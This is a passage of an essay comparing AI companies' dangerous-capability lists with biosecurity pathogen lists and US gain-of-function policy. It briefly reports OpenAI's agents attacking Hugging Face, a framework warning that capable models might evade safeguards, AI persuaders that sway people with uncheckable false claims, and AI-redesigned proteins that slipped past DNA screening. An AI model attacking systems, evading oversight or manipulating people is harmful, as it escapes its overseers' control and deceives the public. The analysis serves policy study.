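A model's capability is no less dangerous because a company cannot test for it, just as a pathogen would be no safer if laboratories could no longer identify it. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to its "Research Categories." Its reasons included the physical barriers to building a bomb, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and the fact that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The physical barriers affect how large the danger is, but the need for a classified setting affects only who can measure it, and the US government presumably could. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests whether they refuse.

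### What an entry does

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches a Critical threshold. It stresses that it can generally reduce risk without reducing capability, through monitoring, tighter security, or limiting access to users it trusts.

The best evidence that such an entry can matter comes from Astra, an OpenAI model. In April 2025 OpenAI defined a Critical level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached it, and *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the company believed it had. Between those dates, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and kept many training and evaluation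 jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI had therefore listed a real hazard some sixteen months before a model reached it, and then spent money and time because of the entry.

Events that same summer also showed that an entry on a list can do little by itself. OpenAI attributed its slowdown partly to a separate incident, in which its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had warned in its framework in 2025 that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get around the company's safeguards, but it had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools.

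OpenAI now wants to go beyond its current framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that in late November the company proposed thresholds for general capability. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. Such a threshold would apply to a very capable model whether or not anyone had named the specific harm it might do.

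A company's list also binds only that company, and only loosely. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind may take into account whether other public models are equally capable and less well guarded. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The companies have a reason for this, since one developer's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. But a laboratory that holds anthrax must secure it even if other laboratories don't secure theirs. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on company frameworks. A list in law can at least apply to all the large developers.

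### Persuasion

The lists differ most clearly on persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

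Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The entry covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind still labels it exploratory. The company recommends only moderate security for such models, because it expects the harm to unfold more slowly than in its other scenarios and thinks society can defend itself.

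Then in May 2026 OpenAI listed manipulation again in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and with the EU's code of practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference. OpenAI defines tiers of risk for the first three, some of them provisional, but none for manipulation, because it believes that monitoring after release will usually work better than testing before it. The bar for harm is also much lower in this document, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI therefore has two lists in force, and only this one includes manipulation.

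There is now good evidence about how persuasive models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

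The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the AI models. They recruited ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than the ordinary workers, 5.6 more than the best tournament performers, and 4.6 more than the debaters. In a later experiment, the models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

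Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

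In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These are large effects in an artificial setting. The participants were paid to take part online, and a campaign can't count on strangers to sit through 15 minutes of argument. The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

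Persuasion meets OpenAI's five criteria better than it probably did in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that it can be measured, and a persuader that beats champion debaters and can hold any number of conversations at once looks net new. Persuasion still fits the other criteria poorly. A shift of 1.9 points might decide a close election, but the path from there to thousands of deaths is long and uncertain, and an effect that mostly fades is hard to call irremediable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can both accept every number in the study and still differ on whether persuasion belongs on their main lists, because they disagree about how fast and how deadly a harm must be to be included. OpenAI leaves it off, while Google DeepMind keeps it on. More experiments of this kind won't settle that disagreement, although evidence of lasting effects from repeated conversations might.

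### Lists borrowed from biology

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024) propose taking the lists from biosecurity more directly. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they suggest redefining the criteria for dual-use research of concern to cover language models. They recognise that the framework had drawbacks as well as advantages in biology, and they value it partly for its political role in raising public awareness of what generative AI can do.

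But only one of the two DURC lists carries over easily to AI. The experimental effects have counterparts, since a regulator can ask whether a model helps someone defeat a vaccine or evade a security system. The list of agents, which let most biologists stop after the first step, has no counterpart. A general-purpose model deals with every subject, so a review of its possible effects could never end that early. The committee would have to review every large model and make the kind of judgement that divided experts over H5N1.

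Specialised biological models are a better fit. Developers train them on data such as DNA or protein sequences and use them to predict or design biological molecules. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 article in *PLOS Computational Biology*, draws on decades of debate about dual-use research to identify which of these models' capabilities matter most. It recommends that evaluators prioritise capabilities that could enable very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and test models for them before release.

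Dangerous capabilities are easier to list for specialized biology models in several ways. A model that only handles protein sequences has a limited range of outputs, so there are fewer unexpected capabilities to look for. Biologists have already spent years defining the harmful effects. And a rule for such models would not affect the rest of AI, much as the select agent rules do not affect most of biology. But useful and dangerous work may be even harder to separate in these models than in a chatbot. A general-purpose model can refuse to discuss vaccine escape and still be useful for many other things, whereas a model built to predict how viruses evade antibodies would be useless without that ability. Testing is also a problem, because the surest way to learn whether a predicted virus is dangerous would be to make it.

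A proposal from February 2026 avoids some of these problems by listing data instead of capabilities. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for data that could do more to give a model dangerous abilities. Unlike a capability, a dataset can be controlled somewhat like a vial. Its owner knows where it is, can keep it on a secure computer, and can decide who uses it before any model has learned from it. Publishing the dataset ends that control, because others can then copy it without an inventory showing anything missing. Data levels would therefore work best for results that laboratories have not yet released. They would do little about a general-purpose model that had learned its biology from ordinary papers and textbooks.

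Peppin and colleagues (2025) question whether anyone yet knows enough to draw up such lists. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* they reviewed the research on two feared routes to harm: language models that give people information and help them plan, and specialised tools that help them design new biological agents. They found that the studies were few, often speculative and limited in method, and concluded that neither kind of model available at the time posed an immediate risk. On their account, specialised models may be easier to describe in a list, but the evidence for listing them was no stronger than for language models.

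Their conclusion about current models is already out of date. Since the studies they reviewed, o3 has outscored most expert virologists at troubleshooting, and Anthropic has activated its stronger biological safeguards. Their criticism of the method holds up better, because on-screen tests still leave out the laboratory work. How much this counts against listing depends on how much proof a regulator should need. Congress ordered the first select agent list without waiting for anyone to use plague bacteria as a weapon.

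## The argument that pathogen lists have the same weakness

Microbiologists have criticized the select agent list for most of its existence, and several of their complaints resemble those made about listing dangerous AI capabilities. New hazards appear before officials have listed them, and a listed name can cover harmless strains while missing dangerous relatives. The harm a microbe does also depends partly on whom it infects. If the critics are right, biologists never had the reliable list of dangers that AI regulators lack, and the contrast between the two fields is overstated.

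The US government accepted much of this criticism in July 2026, though only for decisions about which research to fund.

### What the critics object to

In *Microbial threat lists*, published in *Nature Reviews Microbiology* in 2010, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued against basing security policy on the names of microbes. They also warned that restrictions on listed organisms could hinder research on them and so leave society less prepared for an attack.

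Casadevall and his colleague Liise-anne Pirofski had long argued that disease results from an encounter between a microbe and a host, so virulence can't be a property of the microbe alone. Most people breathe in spores of the mould *Aspergillus* without noticing, but the same spores can kill a patient whose immune system has failed. The same smallpox virus would do far more harm today than in 1970, because countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease was gone. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument about software when they claim that safety is not a property of an AI model.

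The argument is a limited objection to the select agent list, because plague and Ebola are dangerous to almost anybody and a regulator can list them without knowing who will be exposed. It matters more for moderately dangerous organisms, where a judgement about how dangerous they are to typical patients in typical conditions can go out of date.

The National Academies raised a different problem in 2018, in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Their committee ranked the ways someone might misuse new methods for designing and building organisms. It was most concerned about re-creating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and engineering microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body. A re-created virus may be on the select agent list, but a microbe engineered to make a poison in the gut might belong to a species that nobody has thought of regulating. The committee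 concluded that list-based strategies would be insufficient for managing these risks, but it did not say that officials should give them up.

### Horsepox

By then there was a real case. In 2017 it became public that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, and his colleagues had built an infectious horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail. The work took about half a year and cost roughly $100,000. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that virologists believe no longer exists in nature, and it isn't known to harm people. Tonix, the drug company that supported the work, wanted to use the virus to develop a better smallpox vaccine.

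The project alarmed biosecurity experts because a method that works for one poxvirus may well work for another, including smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world officially hold. Horsepox was not a select agent. It was also not among the 15 agents in the 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use research, so an American scientist with a federal grant could have done the same work without a review, even though the types of experiment listed in those policies included re-creating extinct agents.

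Leaving horsepox off the list was reasonable if the question was which viruses could kill people. The experiment was worrying because it showed how to rebuild a large virus, and a list of organisms doesn't cover that kind of knowledge. AI regulators face the same difficulty with capabilities such as long-horizon planning.

### Where one species ends

People can agree that an organism is dangerous but disagree about what to call it. *Bacillus cereus* is a common soil bacterium, best known for causing food poisoning, and a close relative of the anthrax bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*. In the early 2000s, chimpanzees in West Africa died of what looked like anthrax. The cause was a strain closer to *B. cereus* that carried the genes responsible for anthrax's virulence. The listing for *B. anthracis* did not clearly cover this strain, so US regulators added it under its own name in 2016.

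This kind of uncertainty also harms laboratories. A university with a freezer full of old, poorly labelled samples can pay to have them identified, register them, or destroy them, and destruction is often the cheapest way to be sure of complying with the law. By 2016 researchers had documented 13 cases in which ambiguity about the rules led to the destruction of microbial collections. That is few compared with the hundreds of laboratories in the programme, but it includes only the recorded cases, and nobody can now find out how the destroyed samples would have been useful. An AI developer who isn't sure whether a model falls under a listed capability is similarly tempted to make the model refuse a whole subject.

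### Danger and DNA sequences

A genetic sequence is more exact than a species name, but the National Academies' 2010 committee thought that reliable predictions of danger from genes were a long way off. Whether a virus spreads easily or kills its host depends on many genes acting together and on the host. A law based on sequences would need predictions reliable enough to justify a prosecution.

The committee was more hopeful that regulators could use sequences for a smaller task, deciding whether a modified or synthetic genome was close enough to a listed agent to count as that agent. This would clarify what the list covers without extending it to anything new. For anything beyond the list, the committee proposed flagging "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA that biologists associate with harmful properties. Because a flag would prompt a second look and would not by itself make anything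 illegal, such a system can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, which a criminal law can't.

Companies that make DNA to order already do something similar. A customer sends a sequence as a text file, and software compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an employee finds out who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, reported in *Science* on how well this software detects proteins that AI has redesigned. A protein's function depends mainly on its shape, and AI tools can propose many different sequences that should fold into roughly the same shape. The team took 72 proteins of concern, used openly available tools to generate tens of thousands of variants, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs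 reliably detected the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and after most of them updated their programs, screening caught about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

The experiment took place entirely on computers, so it can't show how many of the variants would function. It does show that someone can change the features by which software recognises a listed protein while keeping the protein's predicted function. AI produced the unlisted variants, so in this case progress in AI contributes to the weakness of the biological list. The software's makers restored most of the lost detection by broadening what counted as a match, but they could do this only because a well-intentioned team had found the gap first.

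US screening standards have since moved in the direction this result suggests. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that on October 13, 2026, the federal standard was due to start requiring companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. The guidance that was supposed to explain how had not appeared by October 2. Judging what a single protein does is easier than predicting how a whole organism will behave, which the 2010 committee thought hopeless, but companies would still have to predict function instead of comparing sequences as the old standard required.

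On November 5 the government published a broader policy, which 王 (2026) describes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, based on *Science*'s reporting. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs or more. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought the length limit left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that scientists can modify an organism in many ways without ordering DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the requirement to people without federal funding.

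### How far the similarity goes

Two of the conditions for a closed list are that the hazard is known in advance and that laboratories can test for it. The critics have shown that these hold only for natural pathogens and their close relatives, which weakens any argument that treats biology as the field where listing simply works.

Dangerous pathogens may still be easier to list than dangerous AI capabilities. Most of the dangerous pathogens that someone could steal today have long been known and named. Anyone who wants an unlisted one generally has to make it, which takes skill, equipment and a motive. AI developers produce unlisted capabilities as a by-product of ordinary work and may release them to millions of customers before anyone notices. Unlisted hazards are therefore the exception in biology, though they are becoming more common, and may be routine in AI. Neither field has a good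 estimate of how much of the total danger a list covers.

An opponent of lists can argue from this comparison that if biologists couldn't make a list work, AI regulators can't either. A supporter can reply that the select agent list has always been incomplete and is still useful. The supporter's argument seems stronger for controlling known materials, but US officials have come to agree with the opponent about research that creates new hazards.

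### From a list of agents to a list of outcomes

The government's first step was to lengthen the list. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy to replace those of 2012 and 2014, which covered 15 agents. According to procedures at the University of Utah, the new policy's first category covered every select agent, every pathogen in the highest of the four risk groups used by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and part of the next group down. For human pathogens that NIH had not classified, coverage depended on the recommended level of laboratory containment, so a newly discovered virus could be covered without anyone amending the list.

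The second category depended on a pathogen's properties. It covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", roughly those that scientists had altered in ways that could help them cause a pandemic. The term replaced the vaguer "gain of function", as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the policy as broader than the old rules but narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter control of such research, gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer and more specific than the earlier guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

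The 2024 policy hardly had a chance to work. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set a start date of May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether, in the meantime, the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered. NIH's *Implementation Update* records that NIH withdrew its own instructions for following the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

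The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To meet the definition, research must seek, achieve, or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes with a biological agent. It must also be research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

The seven outcomes closely follow the seven experiment types in the 2012 and 2014 policies, but the list of agents is gone. A biological agent now means any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. That includes bread mould and many strains of *E. coli*. The old agent list exempted nearly all of biology from review. Exemption now depends mostly on the clause about societal consequences.

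### One project under both tests

Suppose an American university applies for an NIH grant to rebuild horsepox from synthetic DNA, as the basis for a safer smallpox vaccine.

Under the 2014 policy, the lead scientist would have looked for horsepox among the 15 agents, not found it, and stopped checking. The 2024 policy would probably have led to the same result after more steps. Horsepox is not a select agent, NIH puts most poxviruses in its second-lowest risk group, and there is little reason to think that horsepox could cause a human pandemic.

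Under the 2026 policy, the scientist has to work through the following questions.

1. *Is horsepox a biological agent?* It caused disease in horses, so it is.
2. *Does the project seek one of the seven outcomes?* The last of the seven is reconstituting an extinct agent, and that is the purpose of the project.
3. *Could the work have significant negative societal consequences?* The examples in the policy include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Horsepox seems unlikely to cause the first, and the second would be a stretch. But the definition also allows for an "information hazard", and a better method of building poxviruses might help someone make smallpox. On the other hand, the Alberta group published its method in 2018, so a second project might add little. A footnote also tells reviewers to weigh the possible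 benefit to vaccines and other medical countermeasures.

If the answer to the third question is yes, the government can't fund the project. If it is no, the scientist attests in writing that the definition doesn't apply, and the application goes ahead like any other.

A middle route covers "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could lead to one of the outcomes but isn't designed to. The scientist and a university committee assess the risks and benefits and plan changes to the experiment to prevent the outcome. A single independent review body for the whole government then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. This route helps a team that might accidentally make a virus more transmissible, but it is of little use to the horsepox team, because the purpose of its experiment is to re-create the virus.

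So the same project is either forbidden or more or less unrestricted, depending on a single judgement on which informed people could easily disagree. The 2014 test could be applied in a minute but arguably gave the wrong answer. The new test at least directs attention to the feature that worried people, though its result is much harder to predict.

Neither test would have covered the actual horsepox project, because a company supported it and the work took place in Canada. The 2026 policy goes slightly further than its predecessors on privately funded work. A university that receives federal funds for life sciences must report each year on risky work that others pay for. But the policy acknowledges that banning such work outright would take an act of Congress.

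### What officials still list

The seven outcomes are still a list, although the government describes the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Most of the outcomes resemble the "experiments of concern" that a National Academies committee set out in 2004, so they have stayed much the same through more than twenty years of rapid change in biology. Over the same period, regulators have repeatedly had to add and remove agents.

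This suggests that harmful results are easier to list than the things that might produce them. AI companies have also written most of their entries as harmful results. But the outcomes have lasted partly because they are so broad. "Enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent" could describe almost any dangerous experiment, including ones nobody has imagined. Such wording rarely needs updating, but it does little to help a scientist decide whether a particular experiment counts.

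The drafters evidently saw the problem in at least one case, because they used a footnote to confirm that the first outcome includes creating mirror organisms. These are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Without the footnote, a general description might not have made clear that they were covered.

The policy also leaves the select agent regulations and export controls unchanged, and it creates a new list of countries, institutions and individuals "of concern", with whom federally funded scientists may not do life-science research. Intelligence, health, agriculture and foreign affairs officials must draw up this list and review it at least once a year. In August 2026 NIH proposed extending its laboratory safety rules to all biohazards, but it still plans to supply its existing risk-group classifications as supporting material, according to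 its *Request for Comment* (2026).

The government still uses lists to decide who may hold a pathogen or take part in research, but it now considers possible outcomes when deciding which experiments to fund. An inspector can check a freezer against a list, but a reviewer has to consider what a proposed experiment might produce because there is no product to check yet.

Work done entirely on a computer is mostly outside the prohibition. A federally funded scientist may develop and use a model that designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that meets the definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

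The exemption protects a lot of useful research, and a design on a screen can't infect anyone. But it is inconsistent with the policy's definition of harm. An information hazard can count as a serious consequence of a laboratory experiment, yet work that produces only information is exempt from the ban. A team could design a dangerous virus and publish the sequence without violating this policy, provided it never proposed to build the virus. The new biosecurity rules therefore don't deal with biological AI models.

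### Is the wording too vague to apply?

Several scientists doubt that anyone can apply the definition consistently. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of *Science*'s coverage, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Lipsitch, who had liked the clarity of the 2024 policy, thought the way officials applied the new one could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall believed it was intended to "put a chill on" infectious disease research generally.

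The text partly supports them. It says that research has "the potential" for an outcome when relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but it doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates reviewable research from prohibited research. It gives examples of significant negative consequences but sets no threshold in deaths or money. OpenAI's framework, though broad, specifies both.

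Penalties make the uncertainty riskier for scientists. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work isn't covered. A cautious university lawyer might well advise against any project near one of the seven outcomes. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, expects real losses from this. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports ASM's view that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease.

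The government argues that a list directs attention to the wrong thing. HHS, the health department, describes the policy as focused on "the potential consequences of research rather than a limited list of pathogens". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), calls it a "paradigm shift" and stresses independent review. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research.

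The horsepox and bird flu cases both support the government's main point. In the case of bird flu, a scientist can no longer avoid review by starting with a low pathogenic strain. The claim by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., that the new safeguards are "clear" is harder to accept. They may become clearer, since the review body has to report its recommendations publicly each year and scientists could learn from them where the boundary lies, but applicants would have few past decisions to consult in the first few years.

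### The missing guidance

Much depends on guidance that agencies have yet to write, and there is some confusion about when it is due. The policy's first section gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue guidance suited to their own missions. Its fourth section gives agencies that fund research 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to send institutions guidance on oversight. Summaries such as *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, from the law firm Butler Snow, mention only the 120-day deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also gives only the 120-day deadline for guidance, and adds that agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to set up the review body.

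NIH had apparently published no such guidance by the middle of November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries as recent as November 16, the day before the shorter deadline, still advised institutions to watch for instructions. NIH had issued guidance on the DNA-screening policy within eight days of that policy's release, setting deadlines of July 13, 2027 for buying DNA from approved suppliers and October 11, 2027 for buying benchtop machines. NIH evidently found it easier to tell scientists where to buy DNA than to tell them which experiments could have significant negative societal consequences.

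As of December 2026, the longer deadline is still several weeks away. Projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research are paused until the agency sets its own requirements, so the hardest part of the new definition is still largely untested.

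## Can dangerous capabilities be foreseen and detected?

An "unforeseen" capability may be of a kind nobody had thought of, may have arrived sooner than expected, or may be stronger than predicted. A regulator writing a list only has to foresee the kind of capability. The CDC could list Ebola without knowing when the next outbreak would come or how many people it would kill.

Capability thresholds require more, because somebody has to notice when a model reaches the stated level. Safeguards also take time to build, so it helps to know roughly when a model will reach that level. Good tests can partly make up for bad forecasts. If a developer could test a model as reliably as a laboratory can identify plague, a wrong forecast might delay the release while engineers finished the safeguards, but the developer would at least know that the model needed them.

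It is possible to foresee a kind of dangerous capability without knowing when it will arrive or what level a model has reached. Anderljung and colleagues named AI help with biological weapons as a danger in 2023. Forecasters were later badly wrong about when it would arrive, and Anthropic's trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the model's level of capability open to argument.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

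Most research on foresight concerns emergence, which is when a larger model has an ability that smaller ones lacked. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, where its score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted continued failure.

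Even a model's developers could misread such a failure. In one test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model with broadly the same design, and it did better than chance.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Better training data may explain the difference. A regulator who learned from one family of models that an ability appears at a certain size could therefore miss it in a smaller model from another company.

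Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
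|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A researcher who counts correct steps would see steady progress down the table, while one who counts only completed tasks would see almost nothing until the model was right about 70 per cent of the time on each step, and then a sudden jump. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success on each question would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

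Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly right arithmetic answers, its scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the cases of emergence other researchers had reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, used one of two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full credit for the right multiple-choice option and none for any other. Finally, they made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

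Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress. On six of their tasks, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, partly because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be completely right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also creates a jump, because a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. They argued that some of the reported cases of emergence were mirages, but did not claim that real emergence is impossible.

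### Why the scoring argument is only partly reassuring

For many dangerous tasks, the strict score is the one that matters. Someone who correctly follows nine of the ten steps in making a weapon may end up with nothing, and a cyberattack that fails at the last stage may do little harm. If a model's chance of completing such a task rises from 3 to 60 per cent, the danger has grown about twentyfold, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

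The argument does offer a possible warning, because a tester who scores each step separately can see a model go from 70 to 80 per cent and work out that whole-task success is about to climb steeply. But the tester has to know the steps, and the formula is only a rough guide because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, the steps are not really independent. A model can also exceed the formula's estimate by checking its own work. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and then fixes half of its mistakes, its effective rate is 95 per cent, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35 to 60 per cent without any improvement in the skills themselves.

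The later paper *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that better scoring doesn't always make performance predictable. It tested five families of models on multiple-choice questions, first measuring the probability a model assigned to the right answer out of everything it could write. On one science test, that probability rose closely in step with computing power for about 90 per cent of the questions. When the probability was recalculated among only the listed options, the figure fell to about 40 per cent.

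A model's score on a multiple-choice test is hard to forecast because it depends on how the model treats the wrong answers as well as the right one. A larger model may become more confident in both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and a forecaster has to predict both changes. Switching to a smoother scoring rule didn't solve this problem.

Chance in training is another difficulty. Networks start from random numbers, and developers of large models usually can't afford to repeat the training to see whether a different set would have changed the result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with small models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained networks from hundreds of different starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned a method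 that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually. But a researcher who trained only one network at each size could see either a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they replaced the last layers of a small language model with random values and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. They did this 80 times, and the model learned to answer the questions in only some of the runs. A model three times as large learned to answer them every time.

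If the same thing happens in the largest models, the best possible forecast of a new ability would be a probability. A company might train a model that lacked a dangerous skill, then train another with the same design and data that had it. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model.

### Predicting a score from general ability

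A more optimistic line of research tries to predict how models will perform on hard tasks from how they perform on easy ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. The scores were so closely correlated that three numbers for each model accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and a single number, roughly the model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent.

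The researchers then assumed that the chance of success on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve as these numbers rise. In a simple version with one ability number *x*, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−*x*). A model at −4 succeeds about 2 per cent of the time, a model at −2 about 12 per cent, and a model at 0 about 50 per cent. Equal gains in ability therefore produce a small improvement and then a large one, and someone who tested only a few models could easily mistake the steep part of the curve for a break in the trend.

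Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and checked it on stronger ones. It worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including multiplication and unscrambling words, often when the weaker models had scored only slightly better than chance. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of much weaker models. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. The researchers published their predictions in May 2024, when some of the models the predictions would apply to did not yet exist. Four months later, they checked the predictions against 20 newer models and found that they held up.

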